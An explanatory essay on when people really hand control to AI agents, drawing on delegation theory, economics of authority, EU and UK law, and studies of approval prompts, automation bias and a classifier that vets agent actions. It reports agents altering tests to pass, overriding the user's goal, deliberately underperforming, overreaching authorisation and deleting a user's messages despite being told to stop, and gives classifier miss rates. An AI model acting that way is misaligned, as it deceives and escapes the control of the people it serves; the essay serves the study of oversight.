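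A certificate with one level for the whole agent, like any other single number, would not show how the agent's autonomy differs between kinds of action. It could instead set a level for each kind, such as level 5 for edits to a test copy of the shop's program and level 4 for releases to the live site. This would resemble the list of functions that the Defense Science Board wanted in place of levels, while keeping terms that a regulator could write into a rule.

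## When has control really been handed over?

A level of autonomy specifies which actions an agent may take without asking, but not who is really deciding. A thermostat switches the heating on and off thousands of times without anyone's approval, yet the people in the house still decide how warm it is. A bank clerk who signs every loan decision but always follows the score on the screen is not deciding any of them. People hand over labour when a system does the work, and they also hand over control when it makes decisions that a person would otherwise make.

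### Work and decisions

In *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998) proposed basing the idea of an agent's autonomy on the kinds and levels of delegation it receives. In their theory, a client delegates by including another party's action in its own plan. How much the client hands over depends partly on how fully it specifies the task.

In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi call delegation closed if the client specifies the task completely and open if the client leaves part of it unspecified. Telling an agent exactly which line of the online shop's discount function to change, and what to change it to, is closed delegation. Telling it to make the discounts correct is open, because the agent has to look for a plan and may have to choose between several. Falcone and Castelfranchi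 call this discretion, meaning that some decision about the task has passed to the agent.

Delegation can also leave the agent to decide when to act. An agent told to cut prices if sales look weak has to decide what counts as weak, and therefore when customers pay less, whereas one told to cut prices by 10 percent if fewer than 50 orders arrive by noon only has to check the order count.

Almost all delegation involves some discretion. Clients often leave details of a task open because they lack the local, up-to-date knowledge to specify them, and even an agent with a fixed plan has to adjust its actions. If every small choice counted as a loss of control, delegating any errand would count. Whether control has been handed over depends more on which decisions pass to the agent and what the client keeps.

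A client can delegate a task and still check the work. Falcone and Castelfranchi list four arrangements: the client checks the result, the agent checks its own work, a third party checks it, or nobody does. In Claude Code's /goal command, a second model acts as the third-party checker. A client who sets an open-ended task and gives up checking may learn of the agent's choices only when something goes wrong.

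An agent can replace the goal while trying to help. Suppose the programmer asks for a repair to the discount function, and the agent notices that the shop would lose money on every discounted sale. It cancels the promotion and leaves the function broken. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this hyper-critical help, because the agent serves an interest the client hadn't considered instead of doing what the client asked. They see a trade-off, since an agent clever enough to spot such problems is also more likely to do something the client didn't expect.

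*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, describes delegation as not only splitting a job into parts but also transferring authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and boundaries. It is easy to give an AI agent authority in the practical sense, such as permission to issue refunds. But the agent can't pay damages or lose its job, so a person or a company will normally have to answer for the refunds. The agent can then hold the authority while a person is accountable for decisions that they didn't make and perhaps couldn't have judged.

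Control is harder to keep when a task passes through a long chain of agents. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. If each agent passes part of its task to the next, a small misunderstanding can travel down the whole chain because no single request looks wrong. Falcone and Castelfranchi noted earlier that parties who each know only their own part can carry out a plan that nobody fully knows.

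### The right to decide and the power to decide

Economists have studied a similar problem inside companies. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors, but top executives may dominate the board. Those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

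Their model has a principal, who starts with the right to decide, and an agent, who looks for projects on her behalf. At most one project can go ahead. The projects all look alike at first, and at least one would be very bad for each party. The principal has probability E of learning what the projects are worth, and the agent has probability e.

If the principal is informed, she picks the option she prefers. If only the agent is informed, he proposes the option he prefers, and she accepts it because choosing for herself would risk a worse one. If neither is informed, the agent says so and nothing happens. If E is the probability that the principal is informed and e the probability that the agent is, the agent's proposal therefore determines the outcome in a share (1 − E)e of cases, although the principal can always overrule him.

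Suppose E is 0.1 and e is 0.9, as they might be for a busy manager with a well-prepared assistant. The table compares what happens when the manager keeps the right to decide and when she gives it to the assistant.

| Whose choice takes effect | She keeps the right | He has the right |
|---|---|---|
| The principal's | E = 10% | (1 − e)E = 1% |
| The agent's | (1 − E)e = 81% | e = 90% |
| Nobody's | (1 − E)(1 − e) = 9% | (1 − E)(1 − e) = 9% |

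Giving the assistant the right to decide raises his share of the decisions only from 81 to 90 percent, because he already had most of the real authority.

The value of the right to overrule depends on how much the two parties' aims differ. Let B be the value to the principal of her favourite project, and αB the value she can expect from the agent's favourite, with α between 0 and 1. Leaving aside the cost of becoming informed, she expects EB + (1 − E)eαB if she keeps the right and eαB + (1 − e)EB if she gives it away. The difference is

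Ee(1 − α)B

When α is 0.8, the right is worth only 1.8 percent of B. It makes a difference only when both parties are informed and disagree.

For the same reason, the number of refusals is a poor measure of control. In a simple version of the model, where α is the chance that both parties prefer the same project, the busy manager overrules her assistant in 1.8 percent of cases. A second manager is informed 90 percent of the time, and her equally well-prepared assistant shares her preference 97.8 percent of the time. She also overrules her assistant in about 1.8 percent of cases, even though she decides 90 percent of cases herself and the busy manager decides only 10 percent. Aghion and Tirole add that subordinates may not propose things they expect a superior to refuse, which lowers the count further.

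A better agent also gives the principal less reason to stay informed. In the model, a small increase in E, the probability that the principal is informed, is worth (1 − αe)B per unit. With α at 0.8, that is 0.6B if the agent is informed half of the time and 0.28B if he is informed 90 percent of the time. So a principal who stops checking a reliable agent may be acting sensibly, though she loses real authority. Overload and urgency also lead principals to check less and lose real authority. A superior with many subordinates learns little about each one's work, and a superior with a deadline investigates briefly and then accepts. Someone supervising several fast AI agents is both overloaded and short of time.

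Aghion and Tirole also describe contingent delegation, which resembles reviewing an agent's work afterwards. The agent starts a project without approval, and the principal can stop it later at a cost. She does so only if the project is bad enough to justify that cost. If undoing an action costs $30, she will reverse a mistake that loses her $50 but leave one that loses her $20.

### How far the model applies to AI

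The information gap is what applies most directly to AI. An agent that has read 200 files has more information than a user who has seen a two-line summary of its edit.

An AI system's aims, like a human agent's, can differ from the principal's, but for different reasons. The human agent gains privately from some projects, for instance through better career prospects. Tomašev and colleagues think most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they cite experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on tests. A badly specified reward can also make a system pursue something its designers didn't intend, so α can be below 1 with or without a hidden agenda.

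The model's main argument for giving authority away is weaker for AI. Human agents work harder to find good projects if they expect nobody to overrule them. A language model's effort on a task doesn't obviously depend on how likely a user is to reject the result.

Two other assumptions make the model too reassuring. The model's agents admit when they know nothing, but Tomašev and colleagues note that current AI models are prone to overconfidence even when they are wrong. If an agent always proposes something and the busy manager can't recognise the guesses, the agent's proposals decide 90 percent of cases, including the 9 percent in which neither of them knows what the project is worth.

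The model also assumes that an uninformed principal does better on average by accepting a proposal than by doing nothing. This is reasonable for an edit that the user can undo, but much less so for an agent that might delete the customer database. In that case, a user who doesn't understand a request may do better to refuse it.

### Control without approving each step

Campaigners and governments debating autonomous weapons have called for "meaningful human control" over them, without agreeing on what that means. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer a definition based on theories of moral responsibility. They argue that a person's presence in the loop is not enough for meaningful control. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on takes part in the process, but lacks the information and options to influence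 it properly.

Their definition has two conditions, called tracking and tracing. Both are necessary.

**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that its behaviour would change to match if either were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A programming agent that passes the discount test by changing the expected answer fails in a similar way, because its behaviour follows the test and not the programmer's reason for wanting the test to pass.

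**Tracing** requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and how its use could affect the world. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be incapable of acting responsibly at the moment of a crash but is responsible for having decided to drink. Control can therefore depend on a decision made well before the event.

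A system can fail the tracing condition even if everyone involved means well. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that military commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. The condition fails because no single person both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use.

Some scholars argue that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others think careful planning before the weapon's release can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with the second view in principle, since a person can control an outcome without being close to it in time or space. But they doubt that current military procedures are sufficient, because a commander may be unable to make the judgements required. These include the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with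 the law in that setting, the chance of enemy tampering and whether anyone could switch it off immediately.

Control can also depend on a system's surroundings. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful control if it drives in a separate lane without them.

The same approach works for the online shop. Suppose a programmer has seen the agent alter tests to make them pass, so she blocks it from editing the test files. She runs it overnight on a copy of the shop's program that isn't connected to the live site, writes extra tests for other prices, and accepts responsibility for the result. This arrangement could meet both conditions even though she approves nothing during the night. A colleague who approves each command without reading it and doesn't know what the agent tends to get wrong doesn't meet the tracing condition.

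The definition leaves open how reliably a system must respond to reasons and whose reasons are relevant. A lending system might follow a bank's reasons closely while ignoring an applicant's reasonable complaint. Meaningful control also doesn't guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may have full control of it, which is why she is to blame.

### What the law counts as a human decision

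Courts and legislators have had to turn the same distinction into rules. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company could try to avoid the rule by having a person issue the final decision.

The EU's Court of Justice considered such a case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score but wouldn't disclose the factors behind it or their weights. It argued that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

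The Court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counts as a decision because of this finding about the banks' behaviour. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank had formal authority over the loan, but the score had most of the real authority.

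The Court also wanted to close the gap that would exist if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The applicant couldn't then require SCHUFA to explain the score as an automated decision, and the bank usually couldn't explain it either because it lacked the information. Under the judgment, Article 22 prohibits such automated decisions in principle, even if nobody complains. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

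Britain now uses a different test, set by the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The provision has been fully in force since February 5, 2026. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The act allows more automated decisions than the old rule did and reserves its main restrictions for those that use sensitive data, such as health records. For other significant automated decisions, organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

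The act doesn't define "meaningful", though ministers can specify cases that do or don't qualify. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide for London's local authorities by LOTI and Shoosmiths, advises that review must be timely, competent and "more than a token gesture". The act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer could have intervened but never looked, though an employer who did the same would probably fail the ordinary test.

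Employers do seem to misjudge how much control they have handed over. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* adds that many had described their tools as supporting human decisions. Thirty employers are too few to establish how common this mistake is across the country, but their cases show that organisations can hand over decisions without noticing.

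**Article 14 of the EU's AI Act** covers how companies design high-risk systems rather than how they reach individual decisions. Providers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, and watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely.

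These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. High-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, including credit scoring, must now comply from December 2, 2027, and systems built into regulated products from August 2, 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The final law fixes these dates (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An earlier proposal would have tied the start to the Commission's view of whether companies had what they needed to comply.

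Each of these tests can miss something that another would catch. The SCHUFA test depends on how strongly a lender relies on a score, so a court needs evidence of what lenders do. The British test depends on a person's part in the decision. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to intervene, but a system could meet that requirement even if its overseers never intervene.

### Five questions to ask of any system

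Combining these theories and laws gives five questions about who has control over a decision:

1. Who sets the goal?
2. Who chooses the means?
3. Who judges the result?
4. Who can stop the system in time?
5. Does that person know enough to do so when it matters?

The questions follow the parts of a loop, except the last, which comes from Aghion and Tirole's model and the tracing condition. The last question deserves the most weight because the other powers are of little use without the knowledge it covers. Adding up the answers into a score would hide its importance.

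| | Thermostat | Agent in an isolated workspace | Rubber-stamped loan score | Training run graded by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | The resident | The programmer | The bank | The developers |
| **Means** | A fixed rule | The agent | The scoring company's software | The training algorithm and the model |
| **Judge** | The device, and the resident's comfort | Tests, then the programmer | The score | A judge model, with some human audits |
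| **Stop** | The resident, at any time | The programmer, before release | The clerk, before the refusal | The developers, who can return to a saved version |
| **Knowledge** | Enough | Enough, if the programmer reviews the work properly | Very little | Depends on the audits |

A thermostat takes many actions without approval but has almost no discretion. The resident sets it to 20 degrees, notices if the room is cold and can turn the dial, so the device has taken over labour but very little control. If an energy company could lower the setting remotely, the company would have some control over the goal, even though the device would work as before.

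**The programming agent** has a lot of discretion because it chooses how to make the repair. If its workspace is isolated, its choices affect nothing outside until the programmer releases the new code, so the programmer can let it work unsupervised for hours and still control what reaches customers. The programmer gives up that control by releasing the code without reviewing it or running adequate tests. The agent's choices then become the shop's decisions, and the isolated workspace no longer protects customers from its mistakes.

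**The loan score** gets more human approval than the thermostat or the programming agent, because a clerk signs every case. But the clerk doesn't know which factors produced the score, so control over individual loans has passed to the scoring system. The bank may still have control at a higher level, because its managers can compare the scores with actual repayments, change the minimum score or find another supplier. These measures don't help an applicant who receives a wrong score, which is why the law applies to individual decisions as well as the bank's policy.

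**The training run** is the hardest case to classify. The developers openly delegate judgement when they let a judge model apply their principles. They can stop the run at any moment, but they know when to stop it only if their audits catch faults that the judge's score doesn't show.

A person has handed over control of a decision when a system's choice normally settles it and nobody with the power to change the outcome knows enough in time to do so. This is a matter of degree. Experiments on human review can measure how often people with the power to intervene notice a problem.

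### Can revocable steps add up to a loss of control?

People often hand over important decisions without losing control for good. A company can dismiss a manager, and a patient can change doctors. By this reasoning, delegation is safe as long as the person who grants authority can take it back.

Several proposals for AI agents let people change how much authority an agent has. Zheng and colleagues use separate scales for capability and permission, so an organisation can raise or lower an agent's permitted autonomy without reassessing its abilities. Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* requires that users be able to suspend, change or revoke an agent's authority. It also requires limits on what the agent may do, oversight that users can understand, a way to contest the agent's actions, and the preservation of people's own practical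 abilities.

That last condition points to a weakness in relying on revocation. Mateescu argues that people who repeatedly delegate a task may lose the practice they need to supervise it. They would keep the right to take the task back, but E in Aghion and Tirole's model would fall, and the arrangement would become harder to reverse.

Suppose a company gives ten kinds of decision to AI agents, one after another. While its staff still handle the others, taking back any one kind costs $10,000. After the tenth, the company closes the department, and rebuilding it would cost $500,000. The company then discovers that the agents' decisions cost it $20,000 a year more in each area than its staff's would have. Each step was revocable when the company took it, and a manager planning one year ahead would have spent the $10,000 to reverse any one of them and save $20,000. The same manager wouldn't reverse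 all ten now, because the $200,000 saved in a year is less than the cost of rebuilding the department.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of argument to whole societies. It points out that economies and governments have served people's interests partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems can do more of this work, institutions depend less on ordinary people and have less reason to respond to them.

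People can lose control to AI systems without any system disobeying them. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to faster and cheaper rivals, so each company has a reason to delegate to AI even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. Changes in one area can also cause changes in another, for example when firms that rely on AI use their wealth to influence the laws that govern it. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose most of their influence over the economy, culture and the state, and that the loss could become effectively irreversible.

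The strength of this argument is that it explains how sensible individual choices could lead to a result that few people want. Even if each client can revoke its own arrangement with a system, a society may not be able to revoke millions of them together, especially if each organisation would lose by acting first. The same could happen in AI development if researchers come to depend on models to check the work of other models.

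But the argument is a forecast, and its conditions may not hold. AI would have to replace people in most of the roles that give them influence, not only in many jobs, and institutions would have to fail to respond over a long period. Governments have often limited competition that harmed the public, for instance through labour and safety laws, and voters can demand rules on AI before they lose the power to enforce them. AI could also help people monitor institutions and coordinate. Kulveit and colleagues show how people could lose control gradually, but they can't show that these countermeasures will fail.

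Being able to revoke a delegation protects control only while people could cope with the consequences of revoking it. An organisation can test this by taking a delegated task back for a day and having its staff do the work. If they can't, the organisation still has a contractual right to revoke the delegation, but that right has lost much of its practical value.

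## Do people who approve or watch an agent control it?

Users of Claude Code accept 93 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). They may have stopped reading the requests, but they could also accept this many while reading each one carefully, because most of what a good programming agent asks to do is harmless.

### What an acceptance rate can't show

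Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 20 of them are harmful. A careful reviewer refuses those 20 and another 50 that are harmless, while a careless reviewer refuses 70 requests at random.

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, out of 20 | 20 | 1.4 on average |
| Harmless requests refused, out of 980 | 50 | 68.6 on average |
| Requests accepted | 93% | 93% |
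| Harmful requests let through | 0% | 93% |

Let h be the share of requests that are harmful, d the chance that the reviewer refuses a harmful request, and f the chance that they refuse a harmless one. The acceptance rate is then

1 − hd − (1−h)f

If 2 percent of requests are harmful and users accept 93 percent of all requests, they could be refusing every harmful request or none of them. They would be refusing 5.1 percent of harmless requests in the first case and 7.1 percent in the second. Harmful requests are so rare that we can't work out from the acceptance rate how many of them users catch. The refusal rates for plans and single requests that Anthropic published later have the same problem, since a user may refuse a safe plan because they'd prefer a different one.

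Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they grew less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. These accounts don't measure how much harm people stop. To measure that, researchers have to know which actions were wrong, so they usually plant the errors themselves.

### What older automation did to its supervisors

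*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants, where operators went from running a process to watching a computer run it. A company installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its work. If the computer uses more factors than a person can, and works faster, the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

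Attention is another limit. Even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

**Loss of skill** makes taking over harder. Skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time only monitoring may no longer be proficient. Operators usually have to step in when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal. They also need time to understand the situation. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. She suggested that operators of automated plants take manual control for a short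 period in every shift, or practise on a simulator.

Researchers call it complacency when people check a system too little because it usually works, and automation bias when they rely on its output instead of looking at the other evidence. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks competing for their attention. People who start an agent so they can do something else are normally in this situation.

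Linda Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes an experiment in which 80 students did simulated flying tasks, such as responding when a gauge entered a red zone. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

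| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the 6 the aid didn't announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses, out of 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved the overall score, but people using it did badly on the events where it failed. Almost a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions. They underestimated how often the aid was right, putting it at about 82 percent when the true figure was 94, but their doubts didn't lead them to look at the gauges.

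Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They calculated a rank correlation (tau, from −1 to 1) for each experiment and averaged the results.

| Outcome | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Performance when it breaks down and a person takes over | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
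| Workload that people report | −0.24 |

The trade-off was steepest in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In those experiments, the first two correlations were +0.68 and −0.90, although only some of the six tested a breakdown. Claude Code chooses the actions even in Manual mode, where the user can only veto them.

These correlations show the direction of the change in performance but not its size, and most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the meta-analysis in a reply to another researcher, doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex real workplaces. That is a good reason not to apply the numbers directly to AI agents. The newer experiments, in which people supervise agents, are more relevant, though also limited.

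### How many errors people catch

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew some Python to complete six tasks with a coding agent. Participants had to get a set of automated tests to pass before handing in the code, and the researchers warned them in the instructions that these tests covered only basic functions. In two of the tasks, the researchers had planted a fault that the tests didn't catch.

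People fixed 28 of these 71 hidden faults (39 percent; one result was missing). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when the code was wrong as when it was right.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did some checking beyond the required tests before approving the code, but much of that checking couldn't have found the fault. One program was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the example in the instructions or testing cancelled charges wouldn't necessarily reveal it.

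| Stage reached | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checking aimed at risks in this particular task | 40 |
| A result that exposed the fault | 35 |
| The person recognised the fault | 30 |
| The person fixed it by this route | 26 |

Two more people fixed the fault in other ways. In five cases, the evidence was on the screen but the person didn't understand it.

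Beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although the beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair itself.

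*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested approval of actions rather than finished code. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were needed for the tasks participants had set. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond those tasks. Each participant used one of three arrangements.

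| Arrangement | Requests per person | Overreaching actions blocked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model passes some actions and asks about the rest | 10 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The person writes standing rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

People who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each one and still let through 40 percent of the overreaching actions. When a model checked the actions first, it flagged all seven that overreached, but people still approved 46 percent of them.

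Some of those approvals may have been deliberate. Nearly everyone allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight, and a traveller may well want $12 of insurance. The study counts any action outside the task as overreach, even if the person was glad of it. It also put nobody's real money or messages at stake. But deliberate choice doesn't explain as easily why at least a third of the people asked in each arrangement let the assistant read private messages.

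### Do better prompts, plans or summaries help?

Many approval requests give too little information for anyone to judge them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in products show a raw command on a single line. A command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 31 of these 105, the prompt didn't tell the user what the command would do to their files, and in 80 the user had switched on automatic approval.

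A clearer description of an action isn't always enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the necessary information may lie outside the action. For example, copying a file to a public folder is harmless unless an earlier step wrote customers' addresses into the file. A person who sees 50 requests one at a time has to remember the earlier ones to notice the problem.

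In Yan's experiment, fewer prompts didn't lead to better decisions, even though they should leave people more attention for each one. One group wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They then approved 67 percent of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40 percent among people who decided on every action individually. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Yan later recruited extra people for the rule-writing group alone. But of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in that group, a person had approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15.

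Users refuse plans much more often than single requests, but there is little evidence on whether they refuse the right plans. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study by He and colleagues in which involving users in planning didn't lead them to trust the agent appropriately.

Their own three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm, suggest why. The participants used or checked an agent that looks things up on the web. One task was to work out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of twelve attempts gave a wrong answer, most often because the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. When the agent did this, only half of the participants noticed. The plan was fine, but the agent made an error in carrying out one step.

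The researchers then tried three kinds of summary. People caught 39 percent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a written explanation that linked to evidence, and 65 percent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. The tasks differed between the summaries, so these results suggest but don't establish that some summaries work better than others.

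In the final study, the researchers built the checklist into a new display and compared it with the original one. Accuracy rose from 73 to 77 percent, too small a change to mean much with 12 participants. Participants found errors faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. A row of green ticks may have reassured them, and some were wrong because the display repeated the agent's account of what it had done.

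Showing people their own mistakes looks more promising. Halfway through the programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues told participants how their first three solutions had done. The share of hidden faults participants fixed then rose from 28 to 51 percent. They found more faults when they checked, though they checked no more often. Practice could explain part of the rise.

The effect of a visible failure may not last. When a task with a hidden fault came straight after one whose tests had failed, people fixed 12 of 24 faults. When a single correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but a drop fits the older research on how quickly good performance makes people relax.

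### Letting a model approve

In Claude Code's auto mode, read-only actions and edits inside the project's folder go ahead without a check. A second model, the classifier, checks other actions, such as commands and web requests, against the user's request and a list of rules. The rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security and bypassing review. The classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so persuasive wording in them can't influence its decision.

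A fast filter allows or flags each action that reaches it. A slower stage, in which the model reasons before answering, reviews the flagged actions. If this stage also blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user.

Anthropic tested this on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

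| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower stage cuts wrong blocks from about 850 to about 40 in 10,000, but it also misses more of the actions it should stop. The company could have chosen a stricter setting, but users who are interrupted too often tend to turn the protection off.

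Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine cases, which is a small number to base a rate on. A true miss rate p is consistent with nine misses, at the usual 95 percent level, if

|9/52 − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1−p)/52)

This holds for any p from about 9 to 30 percent. The 0.4 percent figure is much more precise, between 0.3 and 0.5 percent, because it comes from 10,000 actions. If an agent attempts five overreaching actions in a month and the classifier misses 9 percent of such actions, the chance that at least one gets through is 38 percent. With a miss rate of 17 percent the chance is 61 percent, and with 30 percent it is 83 percent.

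The calculation accounts only for chance. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they don't include overreach that nobody noticed. The classifier might do better or worse on unnoticed overreach.

For the same reason, the test can't show whether the model is better than a human approver. Anthropic doesn't give a miss rate for people, and these cases couldn't provide a fair one, since some are in the set because a person caught them. The company describes auto mode as a big improvement for users who would otherwise skip permissions, and arguably a step backwards for those who carefully approve every action.

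### What approving, watching and reviewing can still prevent

Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing its work afterwards. Most developers' tools also let people approve single actions. These methods differ in what the person knows and what they can still change.

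| | What the person can judge from | What they can still prevent | What they can't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approving each action** | A request, often just a command | Any single action, before it has an effect | Harm that no single request reveals |
| **Watching** | The actions so far and their first results | The rest of a series that has started to go wrong | A harmful action that takes effect at once |
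| **Reviewing afterwards** | The finished work, with tests | The release of faulty work, and repeats of the same mistake | Anything that has already had effects outside |

From the top row to the bottom, the person has better information but less power to prevent harm. Someone who approves an edit to the online shop's discount function can stop it but may not be able to tell that it is wrong. Testing the finished function with several prices can reveal the error, but this is too late if the code has already reached the live site.

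Watching is often the weakest of the three, although it looks like a compromise between the other two. It needs sustained attention, which Bainbridge thought people couldn't give, and a stop command that works. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text in the agent's input, with no software to enforce it. A watcher may also miss what is happening. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites a 2026 study by Li and colleagues in which people rarely noticed that someone had compromised their agent and was using it to deceive them.

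### When a careful person does better than the model

A person is likely to do better than the classifier when the decision is rare and important and depends on something the classifier can't know. The shop's owner may know that a sale starts at midnight, or that another team is using the database the agent is trying to clear. It also helps if the person has the expertise to work out what could go wrong and ten minutes to look. Anthropic says auto mode isn't a replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

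The model is likely to do better on a long run of routine requests because it checks the two-hundredth the same way as the first. A person who has already approved 199 requests, nearly all of them harmless, may be paying less attention by then. At the eight seconds per action that Yan's participants spent, 200 requests take about 27 minutes. They would take 36 hours if each took 10.8 minutes, the time people spent on the programming tasks where they fixed a hidden fault. Checking a finished function is a bigger job than approving a command, but the difference is large enough to show that nobody can carefully check everything an agent does. A user who tries will have very little real authority over the agent's actions, despite having the formal right to refuse each one.

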